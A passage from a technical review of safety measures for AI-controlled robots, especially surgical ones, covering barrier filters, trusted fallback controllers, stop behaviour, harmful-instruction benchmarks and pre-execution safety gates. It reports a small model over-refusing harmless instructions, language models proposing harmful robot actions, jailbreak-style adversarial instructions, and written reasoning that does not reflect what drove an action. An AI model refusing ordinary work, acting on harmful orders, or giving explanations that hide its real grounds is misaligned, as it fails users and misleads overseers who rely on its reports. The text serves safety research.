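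Hu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on 1,600 tabletop episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. When the model could both move and rotate the hand, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unprotected robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that are rare in the model's training data, where the model may behave erratically. The filter also worked on a real arm in two tasks, but Hu and colleagues give no success counts.

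They also prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 31.1% of the episodes. The filter is fast and its mathematics is sound, but the theorem assumes that the language model has identified the right obstacle and that the software has enclosed all of it. In the experiments, the model sometimes named the wrong object, or the software placed it badly or underestimated its size. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the barrier did not cover.

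### A small network that engineers can verify

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system that removes the large model from the safety decision. The large model condenses the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action, using those numbers and readings from simple sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner.

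The small network is simple enough for verification software to analyse. The software searches for regions of sensor readings in which the network never chooses a forbidden action, whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination cannot cause a violation there. Outside those regions, a run-time monitor checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table shows results from simulated navigation tasks.

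| Task | Share of inputs certified | Success without and with the monitor | Violations without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% |

"Certified" here means a statistical bound, and the verifier's target is 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. In 18 runs on a real indoor robot, the version with the monitor had no collisions, while the version without it collided in 27.8% of runs. Both reached the goal in 61.1% of runs. The result is encouraging, but a robot that collided in 15% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

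All of these robots drive or walk, and none uses a cutting tool. FEARL also works only for rules that simple sensors can check. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table, which requires recognizing the glass. A rule against cutting the common bile duct likewise requires recognizing the duct.

A motion can also stay within every limit and still be wrong. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran three robot-control models in simulation and tested how well features of their motion predicted failure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Speed-limit violations scored between 0.41 and 0.69. Frequent reversals of direction scored between 0.79 and 0.93, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is not making progress. Neither measure would detect a surgical robot that slowly and smoothly clips the wrong duct.

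### People who move into the path

A barrier around a fixed object can be set from the object's position alone, but a person may move before the arm stops. Reachability analysis accounts for this by calculating everywhere a robot or a person could be within a given time.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called SARA shield. In each control cycle, the system takes the next short piece of motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to it. It then calculates the space the arm would sweep and the space each part of a nearby person's body could reach, moving at up to 1.6 m/s. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot executes the piece. If they do, and the arm could hit the person too hard, the robot brakes using the manoeuvre verified in the previous cycle.

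If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand can travel 48 cm in that time. So when the worker leans across the path to pick up a tool, the robot has to start slowing down while she is still about half a metre away. If it waits until the arm touches her, it will react too late to reduce the initial impact much.

SARA shield permits light contact. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which people safely tolerated up to 20 times more force when they were free to move away than when the robot trapped them against something. The system therefore checks whether the arm could trap someone and limits its energy accordingly. In Thumm and colleagues' own experiments, this kept contact energy below injury thresholds and let the robot work faster than earlier methods did. The guarantee assumes that sensors track the person with a known maximum error and delay, and that the person does not actively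 move into a harmful contact. A quick grab can also exceed 1.6 m/s.

Engineers can do some of this calculation in advance. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024), the robot uses a precomputed analysis to check whether it can safely reach the goal a person requested. If it can't, it proposes another goal, which is more useful than stopping halfway.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture takes control away from an untrusted program altogether. Nesti and colleagues describe its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor can switch to the trusted controller when the robot nears a dangerous state or when the neural network misses a deadline. Both controllers run on one chip, but isolation software prevents a crash or an attack on the neural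 network's side from affecting the trusted controller. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. For the pendulum, engineers can calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller will restore balance, and they confine the neural network to that set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that this approach leaves the more capable controller little freedom if engineers can certify only a small set. Barrier filters have a different weakness, because they can make the robot chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

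*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents Simplex as a way to limit a learned controller's authority without verifying that controller. This suits language models, which are far too large to verify. Someone still has to decide what the trusted controller should do when it takes over, which is often the hardest part in surgery.

### Emergency stops, watchdogs and lost connections

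On most machines, the trusted controller's job is to stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to do so.

| Stop category | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts power to the actuators immediately | A heavy arm may coast or sag before its brakes hold it |
| 1 | The controller brakes the arm under power, then cuts the power | The controller has to work during braking |
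| 2 | The controller brakes the arm and keeps the power on to hold it in place | The arm could move again if the controller fails |

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. The stop must be category 0 or 1, and someone has to reset it by hand before the machine can restart. A protective stop is usually triggered by a sensor, such as a light curtain that detects someone entering the robot's area. It may be category 2 if a separate function monitors the standstill, and some installations let the robot resume once the area is clear. Industrial rules also set how reliable the parts used for these stops must be.

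A watchdog timer triggers a stop if the controller crashes or freezes, even if nobody notices and presses the stop button. The controller must keep resetting the timer, and the stop is triggered when the timer runs out. With a 50-millisecond watchdog, a tool tip moving at 8 mm/s travels 0.4 mm before the stop begins. The watchdog detects only missed resets, so it will not react to a program that keeps resetting the timer while sending bad commands.

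If the controller repeats the last command, such as "move at 8 mm/s", until a new one arrives, the arm will keep moving after the connection fails. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that sends a second's worth of actions at once creates a similar risk, because the arm can keep executing them after the model stops responding. Each command should therefore carry an expiry time, after which the controller brings the robot to a safe state.

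Robot joints commonly have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so the arm locks when the power fails. A gripper carrying a metal housing also needs to keep its hold without power. A surgical robot may also need a battery, because locking every joint at once can injure the patient.

### When standing still is the wrong response

The right way to stop a surgical robot depends on what its tool is doing. The liver and gallbladder move as the patient breathes, so an arm that locks while holding a needle in either organ can tear the tissue. Cutting the power to a clamp on an artery may release the grip and start a bleed, and pulling the clamp back to a "home" position could be even worse.

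| Situation | Danger of a simple stop | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Tool in open space | Little | Stop and hold |
| Needle in tissue | Moving tissue tears on a rigid needle | Stop pushing, and let the arm yield so that the needle follows the tissue |
| Clamp on an artery | Loss of power opens the jaws | Keep the jaws closed mechanically, and let the arm yield |
| Factory arm pressing a worker against a bench | The brakes hold her there | Back off a little, or release the joints so that others can push the arm away |

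After any of these, the surgical team needs a way to open the jaws by hand and remove the instrument, and a surgeon needs time to notice the problem and take over.

The safety controller also has to detect which situation the robot is in. If it relies on the language model for this, the stop depends on the model again. Sensors can measure the jaw angle and grip force directly, but detecting whether a needle is in tissue is harder. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), a barrier takes effect at the start of each stitch and keeps the robot inside an ellipsoid so that it cannot pull the needle violently and tear the tissue. When the situation is unclear, a sensible default is to stop advancing, leave the jaws as they are and let the arm give way when pushed.

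Two protections can also conflict. In the artery example, a tip 1.5 mm from the artery must retreat at 1 mm/s, but if it is holding a needle in tissue, the retreat drags the needle sideways. The barrier therefore needs a different rule during stitching, such as one that forbids further approach but doesn't force a retreat.

### Wrong distances and moving tissue

The barrier keeps the *measured* distance above 2 mm. If registration is wrong and the artery is 1 mm closer than the system calculates, the tip may come within 1 mm of it, and with a 2 mm error it can touch the artery. Engineers usually add a margin for this. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) places the barrier short of the real wall and ceiling and allows for the arm's imperfect tracking of commands. A fixed margin is easier to choose for a factory wall,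 which stays still, than in an abdomen, where tissue moves.

Suppose breathing pushes the artery towards the tool at 3 mm/s. If the barrier accounts for this, the permitted speed becomes $2(d-2) - 3$, so at a distance of 3 mm the tool must retreat at 1 mm/s. If the barrier treats the artery as fixed, the gap can shrink to 0.5 mm before the tool retreats fast enough to keep up. With the same barrier, an artery moving at 4 mm/s can reach the tip. Kim and colleagues describe the general result that a bounded disturbance enlarges the set in which the system is guaranteed to stay. The developers have to know that bound in advance, and a cough could exceed it. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot* develops a virtual fixture for a beating heart, which moves more regularly.

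The barrier does not protect an artery that is missing from the map, and it protects the wrong bile duct if the labels on the two ducts are swapped.

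## Benchmarks of unsafe proposals and mismatched reasons

The more often a model proposes something dangerous, the more a gate or barrier has to catch. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving the model a hazardous instruction or scene and recording its response with no gate in place.

### Harmful instructions to a hospital robot

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 language models in charge of an imaginary robot in a patient room. Each model received a list of 11 skills the robot could perform and a written description of the room, with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical devices. It then received one of 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an alarm, and either refused or returned a command. A program acknowledged each command as if a robot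 had carried it out, so the test covers the models' decisions but not a robot's movements.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored harm by comparing each response with the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A response that broke at least one principle counted as a violation. The average violation rate was 54.4%, with individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. Most models refused instructions to steal or destroy things more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device, which can sound like ordinary clinical orders. Some of the violations are debatable. For example, one of the 270 instructions is to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which could be the right order if it came from a doctor, and the instruction does not identify the speaker.

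Larger and newer models had lower violation rates. Among 45 models with downloadable weights, an increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a violation rate about 10 percentage points lower, and an increase of one standard deviation in release date with a rate 13 points lower. Models available only through their companies' own services had a median rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for downloadable ones. This is a problem for hospitals, because rules on patient data often lead them to use models they can run themselves. Extra medical training did not reliably help: it lowered the violation rate in only seven of 14 pairs of models.

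Nakao and Takemoto also tried adding a reminder before and after each instruction, telling the model to be a responsible AI. In the 17 worst models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, began refusing almost everything, including 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make it useless as an attendant.

The models came out between January 2024 and April 2026, so even the newest are about eight months old, and nearly all ran with extended reasoning switched off. A low violation rate is good evidence that a model refuses obvious abuse, but it has little bearing on the gallbladder operation. The surgeon who asks for the cystic duct to be clipped and cut means no harm, and refusing would not help the patient.

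### Hazards that nobody mentions

Many accidents begin with a reasonable request in an unsuitable place. *SafeMind* (2025) tests for this with 5,558 samples, each pairing an instruction with a picture. The model writes a sequence of robot actions, and a judge based on GPT-4 compares it with the safety rules for that sample. The table gives the range of safety rates across seven models.

| Source of the danger | Example | Safe responses |
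|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Pour hot water near the dog | 5.1–11.6% |
| The scene | Turn on the microwave, which has a cat in it | 9.5–29.1% |
| The order of steps | Fill the pot before turning on the stove | 31.0–64.3% |
| Breaking a rule stated in the instruction | Add the oil within two steps of switching on the stove | 58.7–90.7% |

The models were far better at following a safety rule stated in the instruction than at working one out for themselves. This is a good reason to include the clip rule in every request to the planner in the gallbladder operation. The best model still broke stated rules in 9.3% of cases, which is a reason to keep the validator as well.

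Refusing tasks can make a model look safe without making it useful. In scenes like the one with the microwave, DeepSeek-VL2 avoided harm 19.7% of the time but completed the task safely only 8.0% of the time. The tested models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now roughly one and a half to two and a half years old, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. The difference between stated and unstated rules is still worth testing again.

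### Unsafe movements in completed tasks

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can hurt someone while following a harmless instruction. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps between two arms. Harm is scored at every step with a margin $q$. For an obstacle, $q$ is the current clearance minus the minimum allowed. A negative $q$ is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning. With the 2 mm limit around an artery and a warning zone of 1 mm, a tool at 2.5 mm would trigger a warning and a tool at 1.5 mm would be in violation.

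Lyu and colleagues then sorted each run by whether the robot finished the task and whether it committed a violation.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

Between 12.5% and 37.5% of the successes were unsafe. The weaker models were also more dangerous when they failed, because they moved the robot badly rather than too little. ACT had violations in 49% of all runs, compared with 21% for OpenVLA-OFT.

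The models had the least trouble with rules about the order of steps and the most with keeping away from hot objects. Changes to the layout or the camera image raised the risk more than ordinary rewording did. The four models date from 2023 to 2025. The stronger ones were also safer, so newer models may well do better on the benchmark, but this would need to be tested.

### Laparoscopic tasks in simulation

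*SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLA models from 2024 and 2025 on eight simulated keyhole surgery tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table shows success rates for four of the tasks.

| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze, with nothing else in view | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle, with nothing else in view | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
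| Clip the right segment of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Carry gauze to a bleeding site and place it there | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

OpenVLA succeeded in 72% of clipping trials, which looks promising beside the other results, but the benchmark records only success or failure and doesn't measure harm. The other 28% could include clips on the wrong segment, clips that missed and arms that never reached the target, and a surgeon would regard these failures very differently.

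The low scores also depend on the training. Sun and colleagues collected just over 800 demonstrations for all eight tasks and trained each model on several tasks at once. When they trained SmolVLA only on picking up gauze, its success rate rose from 0% to 82%. SRT-H, which completed its phase of the operation on all eight gallbladders, learned from far more demonstrations. The benchmark therefore shows that a general-purpose model needs much more than light retraining before it can perform surgery, but it doesn't show the best that such models can do.

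### Black and frozen camera images

None of these tests covers camera failure. In an operation, smoke or blood can cover the lens, or the video link can stall, freezing the image. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulated both faults with two VLA models, π0.5 (2025) and the more recent GR00T N1.7, and also measured contact, force and joint speed.

The two faults can produce almost the same success rate but very different behaviour. In the results below, the wrist camera was faulty from the start, and the version of π0.5 tested received no readings of the robot's own position.

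| Measure | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Runs with sustained force above 100 newtons | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Runs that exceeded a joint's speed limit | 21.3% | 65.3% |

A frozen image is more dangerous here because it looks normal. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. After two and a half seconds, the directions were almost unrelated, because the arm had moved but the models were still responding to the old image.

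A black image can be worse once the robot is holding something, such as a clamp or a metal housing, because the robot may drop it. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, GR00T dropped the object in 6.7% of runs, and in 42.7% if it also lacked position readings.

Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty image with an average of normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the robot knocked another object out of place rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. The robot moved more, but the substitute image gave it no more information about the current scene. In surgery, it would make more sense to detect the fault and put the robot in a safe state. Ordinary software can detect a frozen feed from its timestamps or repeated frames, without relying on the model.

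### Newer models are more capable

General-purpose language models have recently become much better at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor in all ten scenes, but all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

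Language models are also getting better at controlling real robot arms. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, attempting each 30 times. It averaged 41.2% success, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across several benchmarks, and nine of its top ten came out in the previous three months. Two general-purpose language models rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

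Most of the models in the safety benchmarks are well behind current ones. A new score would depend on how engineers connect the model to the robot, as well as on the model itself. Anthropic found that its language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A safety result for one arrangement doesn't apply to the other, even if the model is the same.

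These newer tests mainly measure ability. Artificial Analysis counts some side effects, such as spilled water, but most of its success criteria concern where objects end up. Better control should prevent some accidents, but it will also encourage people to give robots more dangerous work.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act. If the planner writes, "There are clips on both sides, so it is safe to cut," that statement may not be reliable evidence that the cut is safe.

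The explanation is plausible if it fits the scene and the rule, and faithful if it describes what led the model to cut. A planner trained on recorded operations could have learned that cutting usually follows the third clip. It would then cut at that point whether or not the clips had closed, and could write the same sentence to explain why. The reviewer would see no difference in operations where the clips had closed properly.

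Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate faithfulness from usefulness. Writing out reasoning may improve a robot's performance without revealing how the robot chose its action. They define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the reasoning. Let $o$ be the observation, $z$ the final decision in the text and $a$ the action. If someone overwrites $z$ with a different decision $z'$, a faithful model should satisfy

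$$p(a \mid do(z = z'), o) = p(a \mid z').$$

The action should follow the new decision, even if the original image supports the old one. If a driving model's text changes from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right. This definition is demanding because a sentence such as "cut the cystic duct" cannot specify where the scissors should go to the nearest millimetre, so a surgical robot would still need the image to carry out the decision.

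Researchers first ran such tests on models that only produce text. They altered the written reasoning, or made the model answer before it had finished reasoning, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. According to Foutter and colleagues, these experiments showed that a plausible explanation need not reflect the model's computation. Researchers later found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too, and concluded that many of the usual measures are poor at identifying what caused an answer.

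Foutter and colleagues examined a driving model before and after training that rewarded it for following a human driver's path closely. An annotator compared the two versions' written reasoning on 200 samples. The later version often drove more accurately even where its reasoning had not improved or did not match the scene. This is consistent with the written reasoning and the steering being only loosely connected, but the comparison cannot prove it.

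A second model, called Pinocchio, is trained to score whether each part of the reasoning follows from the one before. It checks the scene description against the image, the justification against the description, and the decision and path against the justification. Using this score as a reward improved faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between text and action. It also made the driving model 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in artificially edited scenes.

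The second result is more convincing than a high consistency score alone, because it concerns what the model does when the scene changes. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can match its action perfectly even if the model computed the action some other way. Rewarding consistency could also teach a model to write better justifications for actions it chose on other grounds.

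### Whether the movement matches the plan

Even if the text is correct, the robot may do something else. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, describe a VLA that writes that it will pick up a tin of soup and then grasps the cream cheese. They also call this a lack of faithfulness, but they mean that the movement doesn't achieve what the text describes, not that the text fails to explain the movement.

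In one set of experiments on familiar simulated tasks, the written plans were correct 100% of the time. Most failures came from the part of the model that turns the plan into movement. A person who approved or rejected runs by reading the plans would have approved every run, including the ones that failed.

Wu and colleagues have the vision-language-action model generate several possible movements for each step of its plan. A simulator predicts the outcome of each movement, and a separate vision-language model picks the movement whose outcome best matches the text. The method improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks.

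The method would be harder to use in surgery because the simulator would have to predict how a particular patient's tissue will stretch, tear or bleed. The method also treats the written plan as correct. If the plan is to cut the tube on the left, and that tube is the common bile duct, the method makes the robot more likely to cut it.

Checking the movement alone is no substitute, because, as Gupta notes, whether an action is right also depends on the image and the instruction.

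### What a reviewer can learn from the reasoning

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because it can expose a mistake before the robot moves, and a surgeon can read it without knowing logic or programming. The table shows how this would work for the clip-and-cut task.

| Failure | Would the text reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The planner intends to cut before the last clip | Yes, if it writes out its steps |
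| The planner mistakes an open clip for a closed one | Only if the reviewer also looks at the image |
| The text names the cystic duct, but the scissors go to another structure | No |
| The planner cuts out of habit and gives the clips as its reason | No |

An alarming sentence is therefore much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If the planner writes that it cannot see the second clip but will cut anyway, the robot should stop, whether or not that sentence reflects the planner's actual reasoning. If it writes that both clips are secure, someone still has to check them.

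Developers can also test the planner's behaviour without relying on its explanations. They could take recorded images from just before the cut, edit out one clip and count how often the planner still proposes cutting. If it often does, its usual statement about the clips is worthless as a safeguard. A low count would be reassuring only for images like the edited ones.

### Where benchmark scores mislead

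Handling objects can be much easier in simulation than in reality. The physics software behind *SurgVLA-Bench* works mainly for rigid objects, so Sun and colleagues replaced its contact detection for grasping with a rule that attaches an object to the gripper once its position and movement meet certain conditions. They based those conditions on real experiments, and the rule is reasonable for testing whether a model can reach the gauze. But the simulated gauze cannot slip out of a weak grip or tear in a strong one. Tests on real tissue are needed to find out whether a clip will hold on a wet duct.

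Hazards in invented scenes can be easier to see than those in real surgery. Language models wrote most of the instructions in *SafeMind* and an image generator drew the pictures, then human reviewers removed the poor ones. A picture of a cat in a microwave makes the hazard obvious, whereas fat and inflammation can hide a bile duct. Nakao and Takemoto used GPT models to write the instructions and judge the answers, and checked 45 of the responses by hand. A blind spot shared by those models could affect both the instructions and the scores.

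The percentages also depend on which scenes the developers chose. The 54.4% violation rate comes from 270 harmful instructions of a kind that hospital staff rarely give, such as pushing a patient out of bed, so it is not an estimate of how often a hospital robot would cause harm. That estimate would also require the frequency of each hazard on a ward or in a factory, which none of these benchmarks measures.

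Success scores can miss unsafe behavior during a completed task. Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera while π0.5 tried to put a block in a bowl with a real robot arm. It succeeded in nine of ten trials, but in two of those the robot touched something it should have avoided. In one of Lyu and colleagues' simulated runs, the robot lifted a pot as instructed but spent 62% of the time too close to a hazard and crossed a forbidden boundary.

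## Experiments with checks placed before execution

The benchmarks above record what models propose when nothing checks their commands before the robot acts. Other teams have added a check and counted the dangerous commands it missed and the harmless ones it blocked. SafeGate, by Obi and colleagues, covers the longest span, from when someone gives a command until the robot finishes the task. Its developers designed it for household robots, so a surgical version would need new rules.

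### SafeGate's six stages

In the first stage, a language model lists the hazards. It receives the command, a description of the scene, the known facts about the person the robot is serving and the robot's abilities. It assesses the command on its own, then in this place, then for this person. Each time, it looks for physical injury or damage, psychological harm such as fear, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone will trip over it. For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything can prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists missing information and marks the critical items.

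The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library that draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains the conditions that prevent one class of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved.

The third stage checks fixed rules in order, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. By default, "severe" covers hazards that the model rated high or critical.

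| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing can prevent a severe hazard | Reject |
| 2 | It is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard | Defer and ask |
| 3 | A hazard matches no template | Defer until someone writes one |
| 4 | Critical information is missing | Defer and ask |
| 5 | The model is unsure about a critical hazard | Defer and ask |
| 6 | None of the above | Authorize |

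If the gate authorizes the command, the fourth stage fills in the templates and merges them into a contract. The contract contains invariants that must hold in every state, guards that must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions that must never become true. SafeGate describes the contract in words to the planner, which then writes a plan.

The fifth stage steps through the plan and checks the contract in each state, using an SMT solver. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command. The sixth stage monitors execution. It checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions afterwards. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot restart it.

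The third stage's rules are deterministic, but they use labels assigned by a language model. If the model rates a deadly hazard as moderate, or wrongly marks it as preventable, the first rule will not apply. The planner in Obi and colleagues' version is also a language model. The last two stages run as ordinary software, but on a real robot they depend on cameras and other sensors for the facts they check.

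### The clip-and-cut command in SafeGate

If a surgeon told the robot to clip and divide the cystic duct, the model should list a bile leak and bleeding among the hazards. SafeGate's template library covers homes, so neither hazard would match a template, and the gate would defer until someone wrote one. Deferring is sensible in a setting nobody has prepared the system for.

Obi and colleagues give throwing a knife at a person as an example of a hazard that nothing can prevent, because the danger is part of the action. Cutting a patient could fit the same description, and the gate's first rule would then reject every operation. A surgical version would have to distinguish the injury the surgeon intends from the injuries to avoid.

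With that settled and a suitable template in the library, the next obstacle is missing information, since nobody has told the system whether the surgeon has the critical view of safety. If the model marks this as critical, the gate asks. Once the surgeon confirms the view, the first stage runs again and the gate can authorize the command. The contract might then contain these conditions:

| Part of the contract | Condition |
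|---|---|
| Guard | Before the cut, a clip is on each side of the cutting point |
| Invariant | After the cut, both clips stay on |
| Abort condition | Blood or smoke hides the duct |

Plan A from the earlier example passes, but Plan B, which has two clips on the bile-duct side and none on the gallbladder side, fails at the guard in the fifth stage. Just before the scissors close, the monitor checks the guard again against the current scene, so it can detect a clip that has slipped off. But all six stages depend on the vision software to identify the clips and the duct correctly.

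Another weakness is that the monitor checks only between actions. If blood covers the duct while the scissors are closing, the abort condition has no effect until the cut is over. The monitor can respond only by halting, which is not always safe in surgery.

### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, of which 83 were safe and 100 were unsafe. Most of the rest were ambiguous, so the right response was to ask for more information. The researchers compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly and two systems that check commands against constraints. SELP derives its constraints from the command's wording, while RoboGuard starts from general safety rules.

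| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked six of the 83 safe commands, deferring four and rejecting two. GPT-4o alone blocked 40. SafeGate itself runs on GPT-4o, so the templates and rules around the model made a large difference. Readers cannot tell which of these mattered most, because Obi and colleagues report no tests with one component removed at a time.

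SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, which is a good result, although a gate that misses 3% of such commands would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Its handling of ambiguous commands is more worrying, because it asked for clarification on only 28.3% of them, far less often than GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues describe this as resolving ambiguity through structured reasoning, but they do not report how many of the other ambiguous commands the gate authorized. In surgery, the gate should ask for clarification of a command like "cut the left tube".

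In 30 simulated household scenarios, SafeGate blocked every command, while RoboGuard authorized 28. All 30 commands were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues also ran the contracts and monitor on a physical robot and found them useful, but give no counts. The contracts and monitor, which would enforce the clip rule, therefore have the least evidence behind them.

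### Rules fitted to the scene

A rule such as "do not physically harm anyone" is too vague for a plan validator. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn such rules into temporal-logic formulas for the current scene. The model takes the rules and the robot's map as input and generates written reasoning about each rule. For a map with a person, a drill and a doorway, its output required the robot never to go to the person, never to inspect the drill, and to leave the doorway if it goes there.

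Ordinary software then checks the plan against the safety formulas. If the plan satisfies them, it goes ahead unchanged; if not, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that does. The stated aim is to preserve as much of the user's plan as possible, but the published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or replaces it using the safety formulas alone.

In RoboGuard, the model that writes the formulas never receives the user's instruction, so the wording of an instruction cannot make it drop a rule. On adversarial instructions, designed to get past a model's own refusals, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans from 92% to under 2.5% and still let the robot complete all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it blocked every unsafe plan and allowed the safe ones.

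When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In the doorway example, the model then left out the person and banned the doorway altogether. The software enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the extra failures came from worse formulas.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real run, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about them. It wrote one after the robot detected a person, and would not have done so if the detector had missed that person.

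RoboGuard did much worse in Obi and colleagues' SafeGate tests than in the original tests by Ravichandran and colleagues. The original tests covered seven kinds of openly harmful behaviour by a robot that drives around, which three general rules suited well. Many of the dangers in the SafeGate tests come from missing facts, such as what is in a bottle the robot is to bring to someone. A miss rate measured on one set of commands can be a poor guide to the miss rate on another, and neither set involves surgery.

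### A learned inspector

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to inspect the finished plan. The system has a library of safety rules written in ordinary English. A small network selects the rules that apply to the task and scene, and GPT-5.5 uses them to write a plan. A vision-language model called the Safety Inspector then examines the scene and the plan and returns PASS or FAIL. After a FAIL, it lists the rules that should have applied, and GPT-5.5 writes another plan. After three failures, the robot calls for human help.

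In one demonstration, a real robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf. The system first moved a nearby pair of scissors out of the way without being asked.

Wu and colleagues tested three versions of the Inspector on 390 plans from 30 new scenes. Its verdicts were correct 90.0 to 97.7% of the time, depending on the underlying model, but its full corrections matched the expected answer in only 35.3 to 67.1% of the failures it caught. Even the best version gave about nine wrong verdicts. The published accuracy combines dangerous plans that it passed with safe plans that it failed, although these errors have very different consequences for a check that can block execution.

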